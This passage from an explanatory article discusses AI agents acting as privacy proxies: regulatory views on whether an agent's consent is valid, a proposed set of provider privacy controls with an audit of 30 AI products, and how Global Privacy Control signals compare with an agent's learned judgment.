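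The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is more encouraging. *Innovation opportunities*, part of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, says the regulator is "keen to explore" agents that compare privacy policies and cookie statements with a user's preferences, but doesn't say whether such an agent's consent would be valid. The report also lists the concentration of personal data in assistants as a risk and says that organizations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ICO expects explicit consent for sensitive data to be difficult with agents unless people have a genuine choice, such as using the system without that data.

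Usercentrics, which sells consent-management software and so has a commercial interest in consent banners, takes a stricter view. It says that privacy laws let people appoint someone to exercise their rights but not to make consent choices for them. That is too broad, since the GDPR lets parents consent for young children. But the company also points out that a website has to be able to prove it obtained valid consent, and may not know that an agent clicked the button.

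These doubts mostly concern approvals. Where the law requires people to opt in, a proxy that refuses or does nothing leaves the user protected without needing any authority to consent. This is another reason for a proxy to be more cautious about granting requests than about denying them.

Europe's rules may also change. The Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would affect both the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, which covers cookies. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the proposal, supporting simplification but raising what they called key concerns (EDPB, *115th Plenary meeting*, 2026).

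### Controls over the provider

Kochar and colleagues propose a set of privacy controls that would apply to an agent's provider as well as to third parties. The controls cover whether an agent may be present on a device, what it may collect, what happens to the data afterwards, whether the agent may stay after finishing a task, and which decisions it may make alone. Those on what happens to the data bear most directly on loyalty:

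| Control | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Secondary use | Using the data for targeting, for inferring things about the user, or for advertising and analytics |
| Repurposing | Using the data to train, improve or evaluate AI models |
| Sharing | Passing the data to more tools and agents than the task requires |
| Human review | Letting the provider's employees or contractors see the user's data and the agent's activity |

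None of these is allowed unless the user opts in, except reviews required by law. Current products fall well short of this. In October 2026, the researchers examined the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Where each control applied, 14 of 29 products let users opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising, 7 of 29 let them opt out of analytics or product improvement, and 6 of 30 let them opt out of human review. Only 40% of all the settings and actions had a documented default. The audit didn't test whether the controls work.

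The researchers also built eight prototypes to show that agents can pass a user's preferences along with the data. In one, a patient asked about a blood pressure reading, and the conversation also went to an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug advertising platform. Setting the preferences stopped all three uses without changing the answer the patient got. The result was less reassuring in another prototype, where an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites. The publishers that honored the user's preference stopped logging the visits, but the provider's own log of the agent's actions barely changed.

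The proposal is hard to reconcile with a proxy that learns. Users could let an agent act alone on some types of task, for example when the data isn't sensitive or the action is easy to undo. But Kochar and colleagues say an agent must not express preferences on the user's behalf. A proxy could apply rules its user had set, but inferring a new preference from past decisions would seem to violate that restriction.

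### Fixed signals and learned judgment

The prototypes build on Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that adds a signal, "Sec-GPC: 1", to every request sent to a website, telling the site not to sell or share the user's personal information. Two earlier attempts, the Platform for Privacy Preferences and Do Not Track, failed because nothing forced websites to respond. California law requires businesses to honor Global Privacy Control, and will require every browser to offer it from 2027. Attorneys general in California, Colorado and Connecticut have taken enforcement action over the signal. Kochar and colleagues say compliance is improving steadily but slowly.

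The signal's main strength is that it always means the same thing. A website can't get an exception by offering a discount or showing a countdown timer, and a regulator can check whether the browser sent the signal. A provider couldn't make it slightly more lenient without anyone noticing. A language model's judgment has none of these advantages, and it can change with the wording of a request or an update to the model.

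But the signal can express only one preference. Users can't use it to share a diagnosis with a clinic while withholding it from an employer, and it doesn't stop a site from collecting data for its own use. More signals could distinguish more purposes, but somebody would have to define each one in advance, and users would have to set them all. An agent with learned judgment can deal with a request that nobody anticipated.

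A signal also depends on the recipient's cooperation. A restaurant can ignore a signal sent with a phone number, but it can't use a number that the proxy has withheld. The proxy and the signal are therefore most useful together. The proxy decides whether the restaurant gets the number, and the signal attaches a condition to its use, known in contextual integrity as a transmission principle.

Agents make that condition harder to enforce. A browser sends its signal straight to the website, but an agent booking a trip may pass the user's name and dates to a travel agent's software, which passes them to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The signal has to travel with the data at every step, but the protocols that agents commonly use have no standard field for it. Users often know only the first agent in the chain. They can inspect an agent that runs entirely on their own device to see whether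 it kept their data, but if it runs on a company's servers, they have to trust the company's account.
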